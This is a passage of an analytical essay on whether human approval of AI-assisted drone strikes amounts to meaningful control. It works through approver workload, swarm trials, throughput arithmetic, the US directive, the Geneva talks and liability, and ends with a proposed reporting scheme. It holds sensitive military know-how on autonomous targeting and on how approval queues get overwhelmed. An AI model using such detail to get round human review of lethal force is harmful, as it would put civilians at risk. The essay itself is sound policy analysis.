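
People may spend more time per attack under this arrangement than under individual approval. If six people work on a directive for two eight-hour days and it covers 500 attacks, they spend about 11.5 minutes of work per attack, nearly six times as long as a two-minute review. They don't spend any of that time looking at a particular truck. A directive can forbid attacks within 300 metres of an occupied house, but the drone still has to recognize the house and determine whether anyone is in it.

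Something similar was tested on a small scale in Sweden in January 2026. A drone flying over a snowy range at Karlskoga detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the parameters and pressed the start button, and a standby pilot did not intervene, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). That article retells the report by Amir that mentioned the human-drawn map.

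According to Scaleout, whose software chose the target, a formula scores each object using weights that people can set for the mission, and the drone pursues the object with the highest score. If a higher-scoring object comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes pursuit once its confidence in a new detection passes a threshold. This threshold is similar to the approver's criterion, c, but someone has to set it before anyone has seen the vehicle.

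The two accounts may describe different flights. Scaleout says an Airolit S1 flew without a network connection, while InternetUA says the aircraft was a BAE Systems ALMA with a continuous link. Either way, one successful strike on a test range isn't enough to estimate how often the drone would pick the wrong vehicle in a village.

Advance permission is easier to justify when people can define the target precisely. InternetUA points out that Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters by itself. The Harpy can recognize a working radar by its signal, but "a truck carrying weapons" is much harder to define precisely.

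### One operator and 174 robots

The largest field trials of one-person control took place in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Seiwert and colleagues, 2023) describes how one user controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Earlier research had put the limit at eight to twelve robots per operator.

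The operator reached the larger number by commanding robots in groups. When a person directs robots one by one, the work grows at least in proportion to their number. Automated planning can keep the work closer to constant as robots are added. In one starting plan, the operator drew 14 areas, routes and points on a map and assigned nine group manoeuvres to them, such as scanning everything inside a boundary. The work of individual approval still grows with the number of approvals, since 200 considered approvals take twice as long as 100.

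The trial involved very little approving. The "hostiles" were printed tags, and Taranta and colleagues took part mainly in the scouting phase because their ground robots couldn't navigate precisely enough to enter buildings. The operator also had help from a separate commander who made the decisions, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, and eight or nine people who provided support in the field.

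The scouting results do show how quickly a swarm could overwhelm an approver. In one run, 100 robots detected about 600 tags in roughly 20 minutes. Many of the tags stood for medics, harmless objects or building labels. If only one tag in 20 had led to a proposal, the approver would have received 30 proposals in that time, three times as many as one person could review at two minutes each.

The way the operator gave orders could also cause mistakes. To neutralize a threat, the operator made a gesture on the map, and the software picked the tag nearest the gesture. In a crowded street, that tag might mark the wrong object.

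A second OFFSET team designed its system for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, though its fleet for the final exercise had 183 (*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, 2023). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) estimated the workload of this team's commander during missions with more than a hundred vehicles. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

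In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says the overload typically lasted three to five minutes, often during problems such as high winds. That is tolerable when the robots being supervised can manage on their own, but a target might stay in place for only that long, so a person approving attacks could be overloaded for the entire time available to decide.

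Adams also found that workload rose while the commander was adjusting a ready-made group manoeuvre and fell after the commander sent the order. Launching the prepared mission plan barely changed workload, because the commander only had to press a button. Planning in advance therefore reduces the attention needed during the mission. But if attacks were launched this way, the lower workload would mean that the commander wasn't examining targets at the time.

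A force can use swarms to search for targets while still having a person approve each attack. Bjerknes, quoted in *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, an article from Norway's defence research institute (FFI), imagines a swarm that finds every enemy target in a large area and leaves the operator to decide what to do. One person can then search far more ground, but if the swarm finds 40 targets, reviewing them at two minutes each still takes 80 minutes.

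In the earlier example, 60 proposals arrive in an hour, three of them invalid, and one person reviews 30. If that person approves every valid target and catches half of the invalid ones, about 29 attacks follow, of which an average of 0.75 hit invalid targets. If the person instead gives permission in advance, all 60 attacks go ahead and three hit invalid targets. That is about twice as many attacks and four times as many wrong ones, with no target examined by a person.

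### Gains and costs

These figures assume two-minute reviews unless the table gives another time.

| Remedy | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add an approver | 21 more reviews an hour at 70% utilization | Another trained person with legal authority on every shift |
| Share a queue between two people | Mean wait falls from 18 minutes to 8.5 at 27 proposals each | Approvers must keep reorienting, and criteria vary between them |
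| Prepare the evidence better | Up to 42 reviews an hour instead of 30, if the clerical work disappears | People may accept the summary instead of looking |
| Cap the number of proposals | Protects the time for each review | Some targets escape, and software chooses what people see |
| Merge duplicates | 24 minutes of work instead of 60, if 30 proposals concern 12 vehicles | A wrong merger can send a weapon to an unexamined target |
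| Discard weak proposals | Fewer reviews | Missed targets, and harder cases on average |
| Sort by difficulty | Easy cases wait 45 seconds instead of 6.5 minutes | Hard cases wait about 15 minutes, and missorted ones get too little time |
| Set a minimum review time | Prevents the fastest approvals | More targets expire, and the approver may simply wait |
| Approve a convoy of ten, checking each truck | 75 attacks an hour | Works only for targets close together |
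| Approve a convoy of ten with one review | 300 attacks an hour | Four seconds to identify each truck |
| Authorize an area in advance | The approver's time no longer limits the number of attacks | Nobody examines the individual target before the attack |

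## What do these limits mean for claims of meaningful human control?

Diplomats and campaigners often use the phrase "meaningful human control", but armies and governments disagree about what it requires. A force that authorizes attacks by area and a force whose general spends an hour on each strike can both claim to have it.

### Five wordings and no number

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law writing for the Modern War Institute, describes the report's three elements of such control. The operator and planners need adequate information about the area, why an object was suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be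 accountable for the outcome.

These elements describe the considered approval of one proposal fairly well, but they don't specify how long a person needs to take in the information. Someone who opened every file for one second could claim to have met them.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a philosophical definition of meaningful human control in 2018, with two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do, and to recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

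Suppose a commander wants to spare families. A drone that holds fire because a child has walked up to the truck is tracking that reason, even if nobody is watching the video, but a drone that fires because an exhausted approver clicked "yes" is not. On this definition, a person's approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

American policy avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this requirement applies to the equipment, a weapon could meet it even if its operator were too busy to judge anything. The U.S. Department of War's summary lists a separate requirement that the people who authorize or operate such weapons act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of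 engagement. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive explains which level of judgment is appropriate or who decides.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request input from the operator. This limits how long the weapon may search but sets no limit on how quickly a person may approve its proposals.

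Countries discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. In 2023 their group of experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets such a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. "Scale" could cover the number of attacks per approver, but the group gave no figure. Working drafts from 2024 and 2025 also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

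Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) comes closest to dealing with the approver's problem. It recommends that control extend to speed and scale, so that the work stays within the "cognitive capacities of users", but it doesn't estimate those capacities.

| Standard | What it asks for | Time, rate or number of systems per person |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Adequate information, a positive action and accountability | None |
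| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018 | Tracking and tracing | None |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | A design that allows appropriate human judgment | None |
| Geneva expert group, 2023 | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale, when necessary | Scale, without a figure |
| Human Rights Watch, 2026 | Speed and scale within users' cognitive capacities | Both, without figures |

### Where the directive and the talks stand

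President Trump ordered a new version of the American directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to produce it and required annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Almost two weeks after the deadline, Oliverio still cited the 2023 version as the Pentagon's policy, so the 2023 wording remains the safest guide.

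The order defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A person with a veto could have that ability, and so could someone who only reviews the results afterwards and adjusts the software. If the Pentagon uses this definition in the new directive, the definition won't address whether a person must approve individual attacks.

The text of the old directive did not require such approval either, although officials often imply that it did. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". A year earlier, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 update, had called this supposed requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz 2025).

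A person's approval can still change how the Pentagon's directive classifies a weapon. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous, and such weapons generally don't need the senior review required for many autonomous ones. Ten drones whose operator approves every target without examining it might therefore avoid a review that the same drones would need without the operator. The Pentagon could fix this by revising the directive to consider whether the operator can realistically examine each selection.

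Targeting software that does not fire weapons may fall outside the directive. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole AI-assisted sequence leading to a strike as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. CSIS's broader approach has a clear attraction for the approver, because finding and recommending a target largely determines what there is to approve.

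The treaty's members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. In *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, Travers (2026) described its task as deliberating on the possible basis of a future agreement. At the halfway point, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement. On the third day, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

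Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference ended without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The treaty has 128 members and works by consensus, so a large majority isn't enough. International forums also have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### The argument from throughput

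Critics of fast targeting often make an argument that can be set out in four premises:

1. A force promises that a person approves every strike.
2. An approval amounts to control only if that person has examined the proposal.
3. Examining a proposal takes some minimum time.
4. Proposals arrive faster than the available people can examine them.

If all four are true, either some proposals expire unanswered or people answer them without an examination. The promise is then slow or empty.

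The emptiness can be put as a number:

largest share of approvals that were considered = (approver-hours × 60 / minutes per review) / number of approvals

If ten people together approve 600 attacks in an hour and a proper review takes two minutes, at most 300 of the approvals were properly reviewed. The number would be lower if anyone paused or spent time on attacks they refused.

Each premise has weaknesses. Horowitz shows that the American directive doesn't contain the promise in premise 1, so a government could avoid the argument by no longer making that promise. But it would then have to openly defend unexamined attacks, which officials have been reluctant to do.

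Premise 2 is too strict as written, because a commander can reasonably rely on an analyst who examined the target an hour ago. The argument still holds if "that person" becomes "someone" and the formula includes both the analyst's hours and the time the analyst needs. It is much stronger when applied to a force that has replaced its analysts with software, because there are fewer analyst hours to count.

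Premise 3 is true, but the minimum review time varies enormously with the target. A launcher may take seconds to review and an ordinary car may take a day. Critics can therefore make almost any force look negligent by assuming long reviews, and defenders can make it look careful by assuming short ones. Arguments about whether a force spends enough time on review are useful only if they specify the kind of target.

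Premise 4 is sometimes false. Two approvers on duty around the clock could have given two minutes to each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war. The commander also influences the arrival rate by deciding how many drones to send and how many people to put on shift.

The argument shows that human control of large numbers of armed drones depends on having enough staff, not that it is impossible. It also assumes that slow approval is a failure. For most ground targets, delay means that some of them, such as trucks, escape, and many people would accept that in order to have a person check targets before an attack.

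### Limiting the number of proposals

One response is to limit the rate or scale of attacks so that a person can still approve each one. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots favour something like this. The best reason for it is that an attack's lawfulness often depends on facts specific to the moment, such as who is standing beside the targeted truck. Under a limit, a person keeps looking at those facts. Commanders can also plan around a limit and inspectors can check it, but they can't do either with "appropriate judgment".

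An army that limits how many attacks each person may approve could face an enemy with no such limit. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy has to take account of what adversaries are introducing. This objection to a limit is strongest in air defence. It is weaker elsewhere because a limit per person doesn't cap the size of the force, and an army that wants to approve more attacks can train more approvers. If it can't find enough of them, it can't examine that many attacks, which is useful to know before it buys the drones.

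A single hourly limit would also work poorly, because thirty proposals an hour may be too few for launchers in a field and far too many for cars in a village. The limit could instead be set in minutes of review time. At 70 percent utilization, an approver has 42 minutes of review time in each hour. If a launcher takes half a minute to review and a truck in a village takes five, the approver could review 24 launchers and six trucks. Commanders under pressure would be tempted to put trucks in the category with the shorter review time, so someone else would have to set the categories.

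### Control before the click

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Trabucco argues that the debate concentrates too much on the operator. The article opens with an imagined drone strike. The drone predicts that an enemy vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and requests the operator's permission to fire. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires anyway, killing six noncombatants.

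Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether that operator had meaningful control. Developers had already set the limits of the drone's behaviour, and a campaign planner had decided to use it there and authorized it to strike in remote areas. Trabucco groups these decisions into design, operational planning and tactical engagement, and thinks people can exercise control in all three.

This view has much merit. Someone chose to let the drone fire if the operator didn't answer, and that choice mattered more than anything the operator did in those 15 seconds. The design of the screen matters too. Trabucco suggests that an operator may respond differently to a 95 percent probability that the target is hostile than to a one-in-twenty chance that it isn't, though the two are the same. If the wording can change the operator's answer, the person who wrote it helped make the decision.

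People at the earlier stages, however, know less about the particular target. A planner can exclude towns from the attack area but can't know that a family has stopped for lunch in the desert. Spreading control over many people also makes it easier for each to assume that someone else was exercising it. Trabucco recognizes this "many hands" problem but treats control as "a moving target". Trabucco doesn't say how much control at the earlier stages would make up for its absence at the end, so a force could cite the argument to defend whatever it did.

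Trabucco also objects that requiring a positive action from a person would cancel the advantage of autonomy, since human decisions at this stage can be slow and mistaken. This is true if the advantage is fast firing, but not for a drone that flies most of its mission without a radio link, searches a large area by itself and then requests approval to attack.

Trabucco thinks Article 36's demand for information adds nothing to the law of armed conflict, because attackers already need that information. But this could equally support the demand. If the law already requires the information, an approver who has no time to take it in has a legal problem, and redefining control will not solve it.

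### Attacks that nobody could check in time

More staff can shorten the queue of attacks awaiting approval, but that doesn't help when a single review takes longer than the target stays. If it takes a day to establish whether a car belongs to a militant, and the car will be in reach for five minutes, no number of approvers could meaningfully approve the attack unless someone had established whose car it was beforehand.

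These limits are the best argument for banning some uses outright. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are too unpredictable. Human Rights Watch goes further on targeting software and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states adopt safeguards.

The moratorium is easy to understand but very broad. It would presumably cover software that recognizes a rocket launcher in an empty field, even though a person can confirm that identification in seconds. It would also make armies return to older methods, which led to the Kabul strike. Human Rights Watch could answer that a temporary halt is meant to be broad, and that governments have published too little for anyone to tell safe uses from unsafe ones.

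A force could avoid a ban that covers only autonomous weapons by adding an "approve" button. A better rule would forbid an attack when examining that kind of target takes longer than the time available, even if a person approves it. This rule would allow attacks on launchers and rule out most short-notice attacks on people identified by their phone records. It would be hard for outsiders to enforce, because only the attacker knows what evidence it had.

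### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Some people think approval matters less as software improves. In its order, the White House says it expects AI to enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians. If that happened, requiring approval from a slow and fallible person could lead to more deaths.

Suppose 5 in every 100 proposed attacks are invalid and the approver catches three of them, so two wrong attacks go ahead. With better software, only 1 in 100 is invalid, but the approver now sees invalid proposals so rarely that they catch only a tenth of them. That leaves 0.9 wrong attacks per 100 proposals, compared with 1 if there were no approver. A large staff of approvers would be hard to justify if it prevented only one wrong attack in every 1,000 proposals.

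But better software also tends to produce more proposals. If the old software made 100 a day, it led to two wrong attacks a day. If the new software makes 1,000, it leads to nine wrong attacks a day with an approver and ten without. Civilians in the area would then face about five times as many wrong attacks, even though the software is five times as accurate. A general might reply that the force also destroys roughly ten times as many valid targets, and that the war may end sooner. This is a fair point, but an error rate isn't enough to judge a claim about the whole campaign.

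The argument also depends on knowing the software's error rate where it will be used. Human Rights Watch notes that tests and simulations give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another. Before it stopped requiring human approval, an army would need independent reviewers to examine a large sample of the software's real proposals without time pressure. The case for less human approval is already good when the targets are drones approaching closed airspace, because a mistaken shot there kills almost nobody.

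### Time pressure of one's own making

The duty of precaution requires only "feasible" checks of a target. States usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The duty therefore requires less checking from a patrol under fire than from a planning staff with a week to prepare.

Human Rights Watch argues that whether an overloaded approver gets the same allowance depends on where the pressure came from. An attacker who has chosen an AI-enabled method that shortens the time for verification can't cite the lack of time as an excuse. In its view, feasibility is "not infinitely elastic". The briefing covers software that supports human decisions, not fully autonomous weapons, so it applies directly to a person approving proposals.

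One difficulty with this argument is that attackers choose almost everything about an attack, including its timing. Armies have always sought surprise and speed. If self-imposed time pressure were never an excuse, any commander who attacked at dawn instead of waiting for better photographs would be at fault. No court appears to have applied the argument to proposals made by software.

It becomes more convincing when the sources of time pressure are separated. Suppose a truck will drive off in five minutes and the approver has three other proposals to review first, at two minutes each. The enemy set the five-minute limit, but the attacking force created the six-minute queue by sending enough drones to produce four proposals at once and giving them one approver. If the approver then looks at the truck for only ten seconds, the queue is the reason, because without it the approver would have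 had up to five minutes. The force could also have let the truck go.

A practical test would be whether another approver or fewer drones would have left enough time to verify the targets. If so, the commander could feasibly have provided that time, and whether the targets were verified depended partly on a staffing decision made days earlier. In air defence, neither change would often have helped, because the speed of the incoming missile limits the time available.

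### Who answers for a false approval?

The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. The main question is how to divide that responsibility among the people involved.

The approver is the easiest person to identify, because the log records their name. Human Rights Watch argues that the law presupposes decision-makers with the training, information, time and procedures they need to exercise judgment. An approver who had all four and approved a proposal without examining it is plainly at fault, but one who had nine seconds per proposal and no video is in the "double bind" that Olson described, answerable for something they couldn't control.

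Often, neither the approver nor the commander will be criminally liable. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an approver who honestly trusted the software's label did not have that intent. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent subordinates' crimes, but if the approver committed no crime, there may have been none to prevent, so the overload could protect everyone involved from criminal liability.

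The duty of precaution falls on those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, so an investigator could examine the conduct of the officer who assigned twenty drones to one approver. The state also remains responsible for its armed forces' actions even if no individual is guilty, and it may owe compensation. Holding either the officer or the state responsible requires a record of the approver's workload.

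Allied forces also work under different policy wordings. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site, considers a commander who has seconds to authorize an attack. It identifies three wordings among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law, and offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. Without such procedures, an approver using an ally's software might learn only during an inquiry that each country understood "appropriate" judgment differently.

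### The hearing and the Senate bill

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that can hold hearings but not advance bills, heard testimony on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told it that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Oliverio. Mysyshyn questioned whether a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. Mysyshyn said the person often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software. Witnesses also warned that AI can shape a decision while leaving a person formally responsible for it.

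This testimony makes the same argument about throughput, and adds that an approver with plenty of time may still be unable to challenge a recommendation if nothing on the screen explains it. A legal minimum review time of two minutes would do little to help that person.

The main proposal for a legal minimum is in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. NOTUS reported in June that the bill, which had not yet reached the Senate floor, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share safety test details with Congress. A Senate committee has approved the rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

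Extending the phrase from weapon design to the planning of attacks would be a substantive change, because it would then cover planning software such as Maven. But the bill doesn't define the phrase, so the disagreement over the directive would carry over to the statute. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans are central to decisions to use force. That would stop a future Pentagon from quietly dropping the principle, though a principle this general still wouldn't distinguish a two-minute review from a two-second one.

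Another provision, U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, deals with telling Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements. It would expose formal exceptions, but not approvers who have stopped examining proposals, because that doesn't require a waiver.

Suppliers are unlikely to set the minimum instead. The Pentagon adopted a policy in 2026 that companies must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today, and it took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The policy leaves the minimum to the law, which currently doesn't specify a number.

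### A claim that someone could check

A legislature could ask for figures without first agreeing on a definition of control. Instead of promising that a person approves every strike, a force would report something like this (all the figures are invented):

| Item | Report for one month |
|---|---|
| Kind of attack | Vehicles in built-up areas, found during operations |
| If nobody answers | No attack |
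| Planned limit | 19 proposals per person-hour, with the excess left to expire |
| Time approvers spent on duty | 250 hours |
| Real proposals | 4,000, or 16 per person-hour |
| Outcomes | 3,330 approved, 370 refused, 300 expired |
| Review time | Average 2.2 minutes; one in twenty under 20 seconds, one in twenty over 6 minutes |
| Invalid test proposals | 200, of which approvers refused 140 |
| Valid test proposals | 200, of which approvers accepted 184 |

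An outsider can check whether the figures are consistent. Approvers answered 3,700 real proposals and 400 tests. At the claimed 2.2 minutes each, these would take about 150 hours, which fits within the 250 hours on duty. If the force had reported only 100 hours on duty, at least one of the figures would have to be wrong.

The tests also allow a rough estimate of how many real attacks were mistaken. Approvers refused 70 percent of the invalid tests, 8 percent of the valid ones and 10 percent of the real proposals they answered. If they treated real proposals like tests:

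share of real proposals that were invalid = (10 − 8) / (70 − 8) = 3.2 percent

That is about 119 of the 3,700. Approvers let through 30 percent of invalid tests, so roughly 36 wrong attacks probably went ahead.

With only 200 valid tests, the 8 percent estimate could be off by nearly four points either way, so the number of wrong attacks could be anywhere from zero to about 100. Ten times as many valid tests would narrow the range to about 15 to 56, ignoring other sources of error. The invented force could still truthfully say that a person approved every strike, but that would also be true of a force whose approvers had read nothing.

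The force should report on each kind of target separately, because in a combined report a thousand easy decisions about launchers would hide a hundred careless ones about cars. An average review time could also hide them, so the force should include the spread of review times.

Armies will object that publishing the figures would help an enemy, who could send just enough decoys to exceed the limit. That is a good reason not to publish current limits, but the Pentagon could still give recent figures to Congress in secret and publish older ones after a delay. An inspector from outside the chain of command could choose the test cases.
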